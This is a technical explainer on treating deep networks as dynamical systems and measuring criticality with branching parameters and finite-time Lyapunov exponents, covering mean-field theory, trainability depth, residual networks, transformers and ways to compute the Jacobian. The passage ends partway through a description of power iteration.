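# Lyapunov exponents and branching parameters as measures of criticality in feedforward neural networks

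## Why a deep network can be treated as a dynamical system

A deep neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer is a set of neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activity. To compute the activity of a neuron in the next layer, the network multiplies each activity in the current layer by a weight, adds up the results, subtracts a threshold, and applies a fixed curve called the activation function. Two activation functions are common in this literature: tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged. In a feedforward network, activity travels only from input to output.

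Training a network means finding good weights, usually starting from random ones. A loss function measures the network's error as a single number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer. One example is the squared difference between the two, but image classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which grows as the probability on the correct label falls. Gradient descent computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a slight increase in each weight, and then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

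### Layers as time steps

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a pendulum or a weather model. When time comes in steps, the rule takes the state at one step and returns the state at the next. In a deep network, the activities of each layer similarly determine those of the next. Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, write this as S(t+1) = g(S(t)·W(t)), where S(t) is the list of activities in layer t, W(t) is the table of weights leading out of it, and g is the activation function. Passing an image through L layers is therefore the same as starting a system in one state and running it for L steps.

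Residual networks match a dynamical system especially closely, because each layer adds a correction to the activities it receives instead of replacing them. As *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out, Euler's method for solving a differential equation numerically does the same, adding a small change at each time step.

*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) covers two dynamical systems. One is the passage of an input through the layers. The other is training, where the state is the full set of weights and each update is one time step. Criticality, as used here, concerns the passage of an input, during which the weights stay fixed. Training matters because it changes the weights between measurements.

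### Die out, persist or blow up

In a simple deep network with 50 layers, one neuron per layer and no activation function, each layer multiplies its input by a weight. If the network's input is 1, the output is about 0.005 when every weight is 0.9, 1 when every weight is 1.0, and about 117 when every weight is 1.1. A small change to the input goes through the same multiplications, so raising the input from 1 to 1.01 changes the output by about 0.00005 when the weights are 0.9 and by about 1.17 when they are 1.1.

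The allowed range for the weight narrows with depth. For the output of 50 layers to stay within a factor of ten of the input, the weight has to lie between about 0.955 and 1.047. With 500 layers, the range is 0.9954 to 1.0046.

Networks of realistic width behave in much the same way. Vock and Meisel built one with nine hidden layers of 1,600 neurons each and multiplied all its random weights by a common factor. At a factor of 0.25, activity vanished within a few layers (the subcritical regime), and at 2.0 it grew from layer to layer (the supercritical regime). The critical point lies between these two regimes.

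The activation function can treat a signal and a small disturbance to that signal differently. A tanh neuron whose weighted sum is 3 has an activity of 0.995, close to the maximum. The curve's slope there is only about 0.01, so changing the sum by 0.1 changes the activity by only about 0.001. Researchers therefore use two numbers. The branching parameter, σ, compares the average activity of the output layer with that of the input layer and equals one at the critical point. The maximum finite-time Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how quickly tiny disturbances grow or shrink and equals zero at the critical point.

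### Many neurons at once

With more than one neuron per layer, a disturbance has a direction as well as a size, and a single multiplier per layer no longer describes what happens to it. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, follow a tiny change δx in the input through a fully connected network, one in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer:

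δx(L) = D(L)W(L) ⋯ D(2)W(2) D(1)W(1) δx

Each W is a layer's weight matrix, which mixes the change among the neurons. Each D holds the slopes of the activation function at the neurons' current summed inputs, so D depends on the network's input. The product is the input-output Jacobian, J, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input.

Tiny changes of one fixed size form a small sphere around the input, which J maps to an ellipsoid. The lengths of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, divided by the radius of the sphere, are the singular values of J. The largest, Λ, is the greatest factor by which J can stretch a tiny change. The exponent λ is the logarithm of Λ divided by the number of layers.

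Λ can't be found by looking at each layer separately, because it also depends on how the stretching directions of successive layers line up. Suppose one layer doubles changes in the first of two directions and halves them in the second, while the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a largest singular value of 2, but together they leave every change as it was. If the second layer also doubled changes in the first direction, the two layers would stretch those changes by a factor of 4. Training can change how the layers' stretching directions line up without making any weight much larger.

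### Why a badly placed network does not learn

Learning depends on the same products. Suppose the 50-layer chain has an input of 1 and a target output of 2, and the loss is half the squared difference between output and target. The gradient for any one weight is the output error multiplied by the other 49 weights. Gradient descent here subtracts 0.01 times its gradient from each weight.

| Weight in every layer | Output | Gradient for each weight | Weight after one update | Output after one update |
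|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | −0.011 | 0.9001 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | 1 | −1 | 1.01 | 1.64 |
| 1.1 | 117 | 12,300 | −122 | about 10^104 |

The middle chain moves most of the way to its target in a single update. The first barely moves, although its output is badly wrong, and the update makes the last much worse. A different step size would help the first or last chain for a while, but the step that suits the chain at 0.9 would be far too large once its weights had grown a little.

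In a full network, the gradient calculation runs backwards from the output, carrying an error signal through the same weight matrices and slopes that the disturbance met on its way forward. Storm and colleagues use this to connect λ with training. When most exponents are negative, the weight updates are tiny and early training slows down, and when the largest exponent is too far above zero, the weights grow rapidly and training becomes unstable. These are the vanishing-gradient and exploding-gradient problems. Researchers first struggled with them in recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at every time step. *NAIS-Net* (2018) attributes the development of Long Short-Term Memory, a recurrent design with built-in storage, to the vanishing-gradient problem.

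So there is a good practical reason to start a network near the critical point, but the arithmetic above doesn't show whether the network should still be there after training.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that networks behave in a special way at the boundary is older than deep learning. *What makes a dynamical system computationally powerful?* (Legenstein and Maass, 2005) begins the history of this idea with Stuart Kauffman, who in 1969 simulated networks of on/off elements as a model of gene regulation. Each element read K others and responded according to a randomly chosen rule. In 1986 Derrida and Pomeau calculated how the difference between two copies of such a network changes when they start in slightly different states. If a small fraction y of the elements differ, each element has a chance of about K·y of reading at least one that differs, and a random rule then gives a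 different answer half the time. The fraction that differ at the next step is therefore about K·y/2. Small differences halve at every step when K = 1 and grow by half when K = 3, and K = 2 is the boundary between shrinking and growing.

This is the same chain of multipliers, in a system with no weights. A phase is usually called ordered if nearby starting states become indistinguishable, and chaotic if they separate. Derrida and Pomeau redrew the wiring at random at every step to make the calculation tractable. This drastically simplified Kauffman's networks, but it fits an untrained feedforward network rather well, since each layer has its own random weights.

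The neural version came in 1988, when Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers analysed a recurrent network with random connections. In *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, Pazó (2024) summarises their finding that, in the limit of infinite size, the network passes directly from a uniform resting state to chaos, with the Lyapunov exponent rising gradually from zero. Pazó also shows that this smooth transition depends on the activation function. For S-shaped curves that are steeper a little way out than at the origin, chaos appears abruptly, with the exponent already well above zero.

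*Computation at the Edge of Chaos* (Langton, 1990) popularised the phrase "edge of chaos" through a study of cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that update together. A shared rule table sets each cell's next state from the current states of the cell and its neighbours. Langton sorted the tables by the fraction of entries that do not lead to a chosen "quiet" state. In rings of 128 cells, activity died almost at once when this fraction was low. The automaton took about 60 steps to settle at 0.40 and almost 1,000 at 0.45. Towards 0.75 it settled quickly again, but into disorder. When a small patch of cells was active at the start, the patch shrank if the fraction was below 0.45 and spread if it was above.

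Langton argued that information can travel far only near the transition between order and disorder. On the ordered side it doesn't move, and on the disordered side every local event disturbs so much else that the information turns to noise. Langton also proposed, explicitly as a conjecture, that computation arises spontaneously near such transitions.

Neuroscientists have a related idea, the critical-brain hypothesis, which holds that cortical networks sit close to the transition between activity that fades and activity that grows out of control. The hypothesis is attractive because of the benefits its supporters claim for this state. In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) argue that information transmission, storage, sensitivity to inputs and dynamic range all peak near the transition. Dynamic range is the span between the faintest and the strongest stimulus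 that a network can tell apart. The argument for its peak is that below the critical point faint inputs die out before they reach the output, and above it even faint inputs push the output to its maximum.

Legenstein and Maass point out that a network processing a stream of inputs must keep different input histories distinct while losing irrelevant differences in its starting state. Ordered networks lose these differences well but separate histories poorly, and chaotic networks do the opposite. In simulations by Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004), the best compromise was at the boundary between order and chaos. Those networks were recurrent and received continuing input, so the result doesn't automatically apply to a network that processes a single image.

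The evidence that brains operate near criticality is still disputed. *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, a review that includes a meta-analysis of 143 datasets, describes support as growing at an accelerating pace but acknowledges a "contentious history". Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, ran published criticality tests on two systems that are not critical, and both passed. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and found several overlapping subnetworks at different distances from the critical point. If that holds up, it may be a mistake to look for a single distance for a whole brain.

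Langton's idea also met an early challenge. In 1988 Norman Packard used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate solutions, to evolve cellular automata that decide whether a row of cells starts with more ones than zeros. The evolved rules clustered near the transition to chaos, where the fraction of rule-table entries that output one is about 0.23 or 0.83. This seemed to be independent support for Langton. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993) and got rules clustered much closer to 0.5, far from the transition. They argued that 0.5 is right because the task treats ones and zeros alike, and a rule table that favours zeros tends to wipe out a narrow majority of ones. They could not establish what had produced Packard's clusters, but suspected the details of his genetic algorithm.

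Mitchell and colleagues noted that their results undercut the published evidence for a link between computation and phase transitions but did not disprove the link. Their objection applies well beyond cellular automata. Langton had measured how the automata behaved but had no separate measure of how well they computed, and once there was a task, the task determined the best rule. Anyone who claims that good neural networks are critical has to measure both how the networks behave and how well they perform.

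### Where the analogy strains

A textbook dynamical system applies the same rule at every step, but in a feedforward network the rule changes from layer to layer because each layer has its own weights. The number of neurons can also change, which changes the dimension of the state space. For example, a digit classifier may go from 784 pixels to 1,600 neurons and end with 10 outputs. Its input-output Jacobian J then has at most 10 nonzero singular values, because the network has only 10 outputs.

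The most important difference is that a deep network has finitely many layers. Chaos describes long-run behavior, so a single pass through a network with nine hidden layers can be supercritical but, strictly speaking, not chaotic. For systems that run forever, a theorem guarantees under suitable conditions that the Lyapunov exponent settles to one value, whatever the starting point. There is no such guarantee after finitely many layers, and Storm and colleagues stress that the exponent of a finite network depends on the input. The average over many images can be zero while some images have positive exponents large enough to make training fail. Calling a network critical therefore describes an average over inputs, and the spread around that average can matter as much as the average itself.

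One way to get a long run from a feedforward network is to feed its output back in as its next input, hundreds of times. Feng, Zhang and Lai (2020) did this in *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* and concluded that training pushes image classifiers toward the edge of chaos as they become more accurate. Storm and colleagues used a single pass through small tanh networks trained on squared error and found that the exponents clustered around zero. Vock and Meisel reported in 2025 that successful image classifiers had moved closer to the critical point over a decade of progress. In their 2026 experiments, however, plain gradient descent on handwritten digits drove a network steadily into the supercritical regime, and that network classified more accurately than the versions they held near the critical point. It is therefore unclear whether training moves a deep network toward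 the critical point or away from it.

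## Where the critical point lies in an untrained network

To tell whether training moves a network toward the critical point, we need to know where the network started. Before training, the weights are random, and a short calculation gives the critical point for wide networks. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) derives it using mean-field theory, a technique from physics that replaces the many separate influences on a neuron with their overall statistical effect.

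### From one layer to the next

Suppose every layer has N neurons. The weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance V/N, and the thresholds are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance B. A neuron's summed input, before the activation function acts on it, is a sum of many small random terms, so when N is large the summed inputs in a layer follow a bell curve. Since its mean is zero, the variance q alone describes the summed inputs of the whole layer.

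A neuron with summed input h has activity g(h). Each neuron in the next layer adds up N of these activities, each multiplied by a weight of variance V/N, so the variance in the next layer is

q(next) = V × ⟨g(h)²⟩ + B

where the angle brackets mean an average over the bell curve of variance q. The individual weights have dropped out.

Applying this rule layer after layer usually brings q to a fixed value. In a tanh network without thresholds, that value is zero if V is below 1, so every signal dies out. If V is above 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink toward the same size in between. Random thresholds add a little to q at every layer, which keeps it above zero even when the weights are small. In simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer, Poole and colleagues found that q followed the rule closely and often settled within four layers.

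### The gain of a small disturbance

Now change the summed inputs of one layer by tiny random amounts. A neuron whose input changes by u passes on a change of g′(h)·u, where g′ is the slope of the activation function. The next layer adds up N of these with random weights, and the same arithmetic as before shows that the average squared disturbance is multiplied by

χ = V × ⟨g′(h)²⟩

with h drawn at the settled value of q. Disturbances shrink with depth if χ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and grow if it is above 1 (the chaotic phase). The edge of chaos is χ = 1.

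Since χ is the factor by which a squared distance changes per layer, the disturbance changes by a factor of √χ, and its growth rate per layer is λ = ½ log χ. Some papers omit the ½. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), for example, uses log χ, which is the growth rate of squared distances and has the same sign. Both versions describe a disturbance in a typical direction. The maximum exponent, which follows the most stretched direction, is higher because the edge of chaos fixes only the mean squared singular value of J at 1, as the review chapter *Neural networks* (2023) notes.

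For tanh without thresholds, the slope at zero is 1, so χ = V as long as signals die out, and the critical point is V = 1. A wide tanh network that starts slightly above this point is almost critical, unlike one that starts equally far below it. At V = 0.9, a typical disturbance shrinks to about 7% of its size over 50 layers. At V = 1.1, the calculation gives χ of only about 1.003, and the disturbance grows by about 7% over the same 50 layers. The growth is small because stronger weights push neurons onto the flatter parts of the tanh curve, which cancels nearly all of the extra growth.

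Thresholds also push neurons onto the flatter parts of the curve, so the network needs larger weights to reach χ = 1. With a threshold variance of 0.05, the critical V rises from 1 to about 1.76. The critical settings of V and B form what researchers call the edge-of-chaos line.

Even exactly at V = 1, activity in a tanh network without thresholds slowly fades, with q falling to roughly 1/(2L) after L layers. After 1,000 layers, a signal that started with a typical size of 1 is down to about 0.02. If a disturbance shrinks by the same factor, the maximum exponent λ is only about −0.004, because it is an average per layer. The branching parameter σ is calculated from the two ends of the network, so it is about 0.02. In a network that theory places exactly at the critical point, λ can therefore be close to its critical value of 0 while σ is far from its critical value of 1.

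### How deep a network can be and still learn

Let c be the correlation between the summed inputs that two different network inputs produce at a layer. When c = 1, the network no longer distinguishes the two. In the ordered phase c approaches 1, and near 1 the gap 1 − c is multiplied by χ at each layer. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) gives a correlation depth of −1/log χ, the number of layers over which this gap shrinks by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The depth is about 9.5 layers when χ = 0.9 and about 100 when χ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at χ = 1. In the chaotic phase c approaches a value below 1, and a similar formula gives the depth over which it does so.

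During the backward pass, the average squared gradient is also multiplied by χ at each layer, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. The derivation assumes, unrealistically, that the backward pass uses a fresh set of random weights instead of the ones used in the forward pass. Even so, Schoenholz and colleagues found that gradients shrank or grew exponentially at close to the predicted rates in random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons each, measured on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

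They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers, with V between 1 and 4, on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Networks learned when their depth was less than about six correlation depths, which is about 57 layers at χ = 0.9 and about 600 at χ = 0.99. At six correlation depths, the gap between two inputs has shrunk about 400-fold. The theory doesn't explain the factor of six, but it held for both datasets, for two training algorithms and for short and long training runs. They measured accuracy on the training images after a set number of steps, so the result concerns whether and how fast a network learns, and is little evidence of how well it does on new images.

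The result also applies to networks with no critical point, such as those trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons each time the network processes an example. Two copies of the same image are then processed by different sets of neurons and their activations diverge, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point and the sharp transition disappears. Switching off 1% of neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

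### A worked critical weight scale

The theory papers set the variance of each weight to V/N, where N is the width, so the critical V is the same for every wide network. Practical code and some experiments don't scale the variance this way, so their critical weight size depends on the width.

Vock and Meisel, in their 2025 paper, simulated such networks with 1,000 layers and between 25 and 1,600 neurons in each. The activation function was 1.7159·tanh(0.6666x), and the weights were uniform random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05, all multiplied by a common factor m. The critical m can be worked out in three steps:

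1. A uniform random number between −0.05m and 0.05m has variance (0.05m)²/3, so V = N × 0.000833 × m².
2. The slope of the activation function at zero is 1.7159 × 0.6666 = 1.144, and its square is 1.308.
3. There are no thresholds, so signals die out below the critical point and χ = 1.308 × V. Setting this to 1 gives m = 30.3/√N.

| Neurons per layer | Critical multiplier m |
|---|---|
| 25 | 6.06 |
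| 100 | 3.03 |
| 400 | 1.51 |
| 1,600 | 0.76 |

The square root appears because a neuron with N inputs adds up N random terms, and the variance of the sum is N times the variance of one term. If the weight variance stayed fixed, the summed inputs would grow as the network got wider, so the weights have to shrink as N to the power −½ to compensate.

Vock and Meisel located the critical point in their simulations by finding where the maximum exponent crosses zero, and fitted the results with a power law in N plus a constant. The fitted exponent is −0.545, slightly steeper than −½. The units of the fit are unclear, so only the exponents can be compared. Part of the difference arises because random variation between layers lowers the long-run growth rate, so a narrow network needs slightly stronger weights than the infinite-width formula gives. This effect is only about 2% at 25 neurons, too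 small to explain the whole difference. The added constant probably matters more, because a positive constant forces the power-law part of the curve to fall more steeply to pass through the same points. Vock and Meisel describe the shift as a finite-size effect of the kind seen near phase transitions. Under mean-field theory, most of it appears to be a simple scaling effect that would disappear if the weights were scaled by 1/√N.

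### The activation function

ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so its average squared slope is ½ whatever the size of the signal, and χ = V/2. The only critical setting is V = 2 with zero thresholds. Nonzero thresholds would add to q at every layer, and nothing would offset the increase. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) point out in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* that He and colleagues had recommended this setting in 2015 for a simpler reason, to keep the size of signals constant. Smooth activation functions such as tanh have a line of critical settings.

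Even on the edge of chaos, two inputs become more alike with each layer, but the gap between them shrinks as a power of depth instead of exponentially. Hayou and colleagues proved that it falls as 1/l² for ReLU and as 1/l for smooth activation functions, where l is the number of layers. After 200 layers, the gap is about 0.001 for ReLU and roughly 0.2 for tanh with a small threshold variance.

In networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons, those that started on the edge of chaos classified 93.6% of MNIST test images correctly with ReLU and 97.2% with tanh after 100 passes through the training images. Those that started in the ordered phase stayed at about 10%, which is chance. The best starting point on the edge of chaos also depended on depth. For tanh networks, the best standard deviation for the initial biases was 0.08 with 30 layers and 0.02 with 200.

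### Residual connections

*Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) analyses fully connected residual networks. In the simplest version, the gain per layer is 1 + V⟨g′(h)²⟩, where the 1 comes from the activity that passes straight through. The gain can't fall below 1, so gradients can't vanish and these networks are, strictly speaking, always supercritical.

How supercritical a residual network is depends on its activation function. With tanh, q keeps rising with depth, more neurons reach the flat parts of the curve, and the gain falls toward 1. The logarithm of a disturbance then grows in proportion to the square root of the depth. At V = 1, this gives λ ≈ 0.53/√L for a typical disturbance in a network with L layers, or about 0.05 at 100 layers and 0.005 at 10,000. Yang and Schoenholz describe such networks as hovering over the edge of chaos. With ReLU, the growth stays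 exponential, and in one of their simulations the values overflowed after around 100 layers.

Yang and Schoenholz's training runs on MNIST are hard to reconcile with a simple rule about criticality. With tanh, the best starting point depended on how much gradients exploded, and the largest V that still gave the best accuracy was about 170 divided by the depth. With ReLU, accuracy was highest for the networks whose signals and gradients exploded most, provided the numbers stayed within the computer's range. Yang and Schoenholz explain this by how far the network pulls different inputs apart. The angle between two inputs, which defines the ordered and chaotic phases, did not predict accuracy in any of their experiments. Their networks had no convolutions or normalisation, which practical residual networks normally have.

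### Normalisation and attention

Normalisation layers rescale activity as it passes through a network. Layer normalisation, in its simplest form, scales the vector of activities to a fixed length, so a signal can't vanish or explode there, however large the preceding weights are. The length then gives no information about criticality, but the direction still does, because the activity vectors for two inputs can turn toward or away from each other.

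Batch normalisation rescales each neuron according to its average and spread over a batch of training examples. Hayou and colleagues added it to 200-layer networks whose starting weights already put them on the edge of chaos. The accuracy of ReLU networks barely changed, but that of tanh networks dropped from 97.2% to about 10.7%. They suspect that the first training update changes the normalisation's own adjustable parameters and so moves the network off the edge of chaos.

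Transformers, the design behind large language models, process a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or image. Each layer has an attention step, which replaces each token's list of activities with a weighted average over all the tokens, and a small feedforward network that acts on each token separately. Averaging makes the tokens more alike, and Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, showed that with attention alone the tokens of a deep random transformer all end up on a single line. The feedforward steps can push them apart again. The balance between the two steps determines whether the network is in an ordered phase, where tokens collapse together, or a chaotic phase, where they repel each other.

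In a plain feedforward network, a single number, χ, determines both whether inputs converge and whether gradients vanish. In a transformer, these depend on separate exponents. Cowsik and colleagues derived one for the angles between tokens and another for the gradients, which together give four phases instead of two. In their experiments, the two exponents at the start of training predicted the test loss at the end, and the loss was lowest when both were zero. The derivation assumes that all pairs of tokens start at the same angle, and it covers transformers with a single attention unit per layer.

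Transformers can also fail in a way that has no counterpart in feedforward networks. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* describes entropy collapse, in which attention concentrates so heavily on certain tokens that training becomes unstable. This is separate from the collapse of tokens into similar representations, so a transformer could keep its tokens distinct at initialization and still train badly.

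### Mixing two kinds of neuron

Most of these studies change the weights to reach the critical point. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, change the activation functions instead. They randomly assign each neuron a fixed activation function. A fraction p of the neurons get Swish, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth relative of ReLU, and the rest get tanh.

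Mixing Swish neurons into a tanh network can cancel the slow fading of its activity. For small input variance q, the average squared activity of tanh neurons is about q − 2q², and that of Swish neurons is about q/4 + 3q²/16. The weights can be chosen so that the terms in q stay the same from layer to layer. The q² terms are negative for tanh, which makes activity fade, and positive for Swish, which makes it grow. If p is the fraction of Swish neurons, these terms cancel when 3p/16 = 2(1 − p), which gives p = 32/35, or about 0.91. Activity then neither fades nor grows, as in a ReLU network, but every neuron is smooth. This is useful for methods that need second derivatives, such as neural networks that solve physics equations. Mixing tanh with ReLU doesn't work, because ReLU has no q² term and even a few tanh neurons make the activity fade.

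The figure of 0.91 holds only for weak inputs. In random networks with 20 layers of 500 neurons, Lesser and Chowdhury found the transition at about p = 0.83 for inputs of variance 1 and about p = 0.89 for inputs of variance 0.05. They also measured λ by following a small random disturbance and rescaling it after every layer. It crossed zero at about p = 0.83, the same value as the transition for variance 1.

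Lesser and Chowdhury then trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. On both, test accuracy was highest at an intermediate p. The best p was close to 0.83 on MNIST but farther away on Fashion-MNIST. They take this as confirmation that the critical point matters for learning.

Lesser and Chowdhury's small networks did best at an intermediate p, which sets the mix of tanh and Swish neurons, but crediting this to criticality seems too strong. Their own theory implies that a shallow network is insensitive to p, because signals have too few layers in which to fade or grow, and these networks had only two hidden layers. In another experiment, they trained a much larger network on Fashion-MNIST after giving half of the training images random labels. Networks with mostly tanh neurons memorised the wrong labels fastest.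 Mixtures near the critical point reached their best test accuracy sooner than networks with mostly Swish neurons and kept it longer than those with mostly tanh. Lesser and Chowdhury attribute this to the variety of neurons, which makes it harder for groups of identical ones to cooperate in memorising. Variety could also explain why an intermediate p worked best in the small networks. Testing deep networks, where the theory predicts a sharp peak at the critical p, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

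### What changes once the weights are trained

These calculations all assume random, independent weights. The experiments show that χ at the start of training is a good guide to whether a deep network will learn, but the variance of the trained weights doesn't give the trained network's χ.

In a layer of 1,600 neurons with V = 1, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.025. Adding 0.0025, a tenth of that, to every weight raises V only to 1.01, so the formula for χ gives almost the same value. But a disturbance that raises all the activities equally now grows about fourfold across the layer, because the 1,600 added contributions to each neuron's input all have the same sign. If every layer of a tanh network has this change, and the activities are small enough for the slopes to stay near 1, the disturbance grows about fourfold per layer.

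Training makes small changes to each weight, but these changes are coordinated across many weights because they all depend on the same errors on the same data. The only way to find out where a trained network lies relative to the critical point is therefore to measure it, one input at a time.

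## The maximum finite-time Lyapunov exponent and how it is computed

The Lyapunov exponent comes from the study of systems that run for a very long time. Start such a system in two almost identical states that differ by δx(0), and let δx(t) be the difference after t steps. The classical exponent is

λ = lim (t → ∞) (1/t) log( |δx(t)| / |δx(0)| )

with the natural logarithm. If the difference doubles at every step, λ is log 2, or 0.69, and if it halves, λ is −0.69.

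Because of the limit, λ is the same for almost every starting point. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) states this result, *Oseledets' theorem*, for ergodic systems, where almost every run ends up covering the same states. λ also hardly depends on the direction of the initial difference, because nearly every difference has some component along the fastest-growing direction, and that component eventually outgrows the others.

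A feedforward network stops after L layers, so both the input and the direction matter. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) therefore uses only finite-time exponents for transformers. Someone has to choose the direction of the initial difference, and the convention is to take the worst case. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, write the exponent at an input x as a maximum over all directions u of length 1:

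λ(x) = max (1/L) log |J(x)u| = (1/L) log Λ(x)

As before, J(x) is the input-output Jacobian at x and Λ(x) is its largest singular value.

A chain of ten tanh neurons, one per layer and with every weight equal to 1.2, shows how much the exponent can vary with the input. An input of 0 stays at 0, where the slope of tanh is 1, so each layer multiplies a small disturbance by 1.2 and λ = 0.18. An input of 0.66 also stays fixed, but the slope there is only 0.57, so each layer multiplies the disturbance by 0.68 and λ = −0.39. At an input of 0.1, λ is about 0.09. The chain pushes positive inputs toward 0.66 and negative ones toward −0.66, so the exponent is largest at 0, where the two groups separate. Storm and colleagues found the same pattern in trained classifiers.

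A network therefore has a distribution of exponents, and its summary value depends on how they are averaged. Suppose a ten-layer network has Λ = 100 on half its images and Λ = 0.01 on the other half. The average of λ is 0, which looks critical, but the average of Λ is 50, which gives an exponent of 0.39.

### Where the measurement starts and stops

The end point of J is also a choice. It can be the classifier's last hidden layer, the raw scores (logits) computed from that layer, or the probabilities computed from the logits. Panahi and colleagues show that the exponent can behave quite differently at each of these points, and that the loss function also matters. In their simplest case, a classifier has perfectly learned two classes of data, each a round bell-shaped cloud with the same spread. The table gives Λ for clouds whose centres are four standard deviations apart.

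| Where J ends | Λ at the boundary between the classes | Λ at the centre of a class |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 1 | 0.0013 |
| Logits, trained with cross-entropy | 4 | 4 |
| Logits, trained with squared error | 2 | 0.0027 |

All three rows have the same decision boundary, but at the centre of a class λ is positive if J ends at the cross-entropy logits and strongly negative if it ends at the probabilities. Real data and networks are messier, but this result is a good reason not to compare exponents across experiments with different losses or end points. For example, Storm and colleagues end J at the last hidden layer, while Vock and Meisel end it at the output.

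λ also depends on the units of the input. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 doubles the size of any change to the image, so Λ halves if the network is adjusted to give the same outputs. That lowers λ by 0.07 in a network with ten layers and by 0.0007 in one with a thousand. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, make a related point about networks whose depth is continuous, so that activity follows a differential equation. The frame in which one measures the initial difference matters little over infinite time, but it can change the exponent considerably over a short time.

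Dividing by L makes λ depend on depth. A network with Λ = 100 has λ = 0.46 if it has ten layers and λ = 0.046 if it has a hundred. The deeper network looks ten times closer to the critical point, although both stretch a disturbance by the same total amount, and exploding gradients depend on the total. In their 2025 comparison of image classifiers, Vock and Meisel divided by the number of modules, the components from which the software assembles a network. They recognised that this makes λ depend partly on the network's structure, and reported Λ separately. Λ seems to me the safer measure for comparing networks of different depths.

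### Two layers of equal strength

The following example has two neurons per layer and no activation function. The first weight matrix is the same in both networks:

W(1) = diag(2, 0.5)

It doubles a change in the first direction and halves a change in the second. The second weight matrix is one of these:

- W(2) = diag(0.5, 1), which halves the first direction and leaves the second alone.
- W(2) = [[0, 0.5], [1, 0]], which swaps the two directions, halving what was in the second and leaving the first at full strength.

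Both versions of W(2) have singular values 1 and 0.5, so the singular values of the separate layers can't distinguish the two networks. With the diagonal version, J = diag(1, 0.5), so Λ = 1 and λ = 0. With the swapping version, J = [[0, 0.25], [2, 0]], so Λ = 2 and λ = ½ log 2 = 0.35. The first network is critical and the second is supercritical only because their layers' stretching directions line up differently.

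The product of the layers' largest singular values is 2 for both networks. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this product is only an upper bound on Λ. It is exact for the swapping network but too large by a factor of 2 for the diagonal one, and the gap can widen with every layer.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured how well adjacent layers line up in three large language models. They compared the 64 directions into which one layer writes most strongly with the 64 to which the next layer responds most strongly. The overlap was at or near 0.016, the value expected for two random sets of 64 directions out of 4,096. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* reports that training the Pythia family of language models made each layer stretch disturbances more, while the stretched directions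 of consecutive layers became less aligned. Looking only at individual layers would therefore overestimate how far training moved these models toward the supercritical side.

### Building J in full

The most direct method computes every entry of J and then its singular values. Automatic differentiation, the part of deep-learning software that applies the chain rule to each operation, can run backwards from one output and return its derivatives with respect to every input, which form one row of J. A digit classifier with ten outputs therefore needs ten backward passes per image, and the singular values of the resulting 10 by 784 matrix take almost no time to compute. Vock and Meisel calculate λ this way.

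The amount of computation grows with the number of outputs. With 1,000 classes and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, J has about 150 million entries, or 0.6 gigabytes for a single image. Feng and colleagues found that the full matrix took too much computation for their deepest image classifiers and switched to another method. Computing exact Jacobians is still feasible for large models. Fernando and Guitchounts did so for every layer of their language models on 1,000 text samples.

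The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. It is exact up to floating-point error, which matters in very deep networks. If every layer doubles a disturbance, for example, single-precision numbers overflow after 128 layers. Rescaling the product every few layers and keeping a running total of the logarithms of the scale factors prevents this.

### Power iteration

To find Λ there is no need to write J down. Power iteration starts with a random direction v in the space of inputs and repeats three steps:

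1. Multiply v by J. Forward differentiation does this in one pass through the network.
2. Multiply the result by the transpose of J, which takes one backward pass.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new v.

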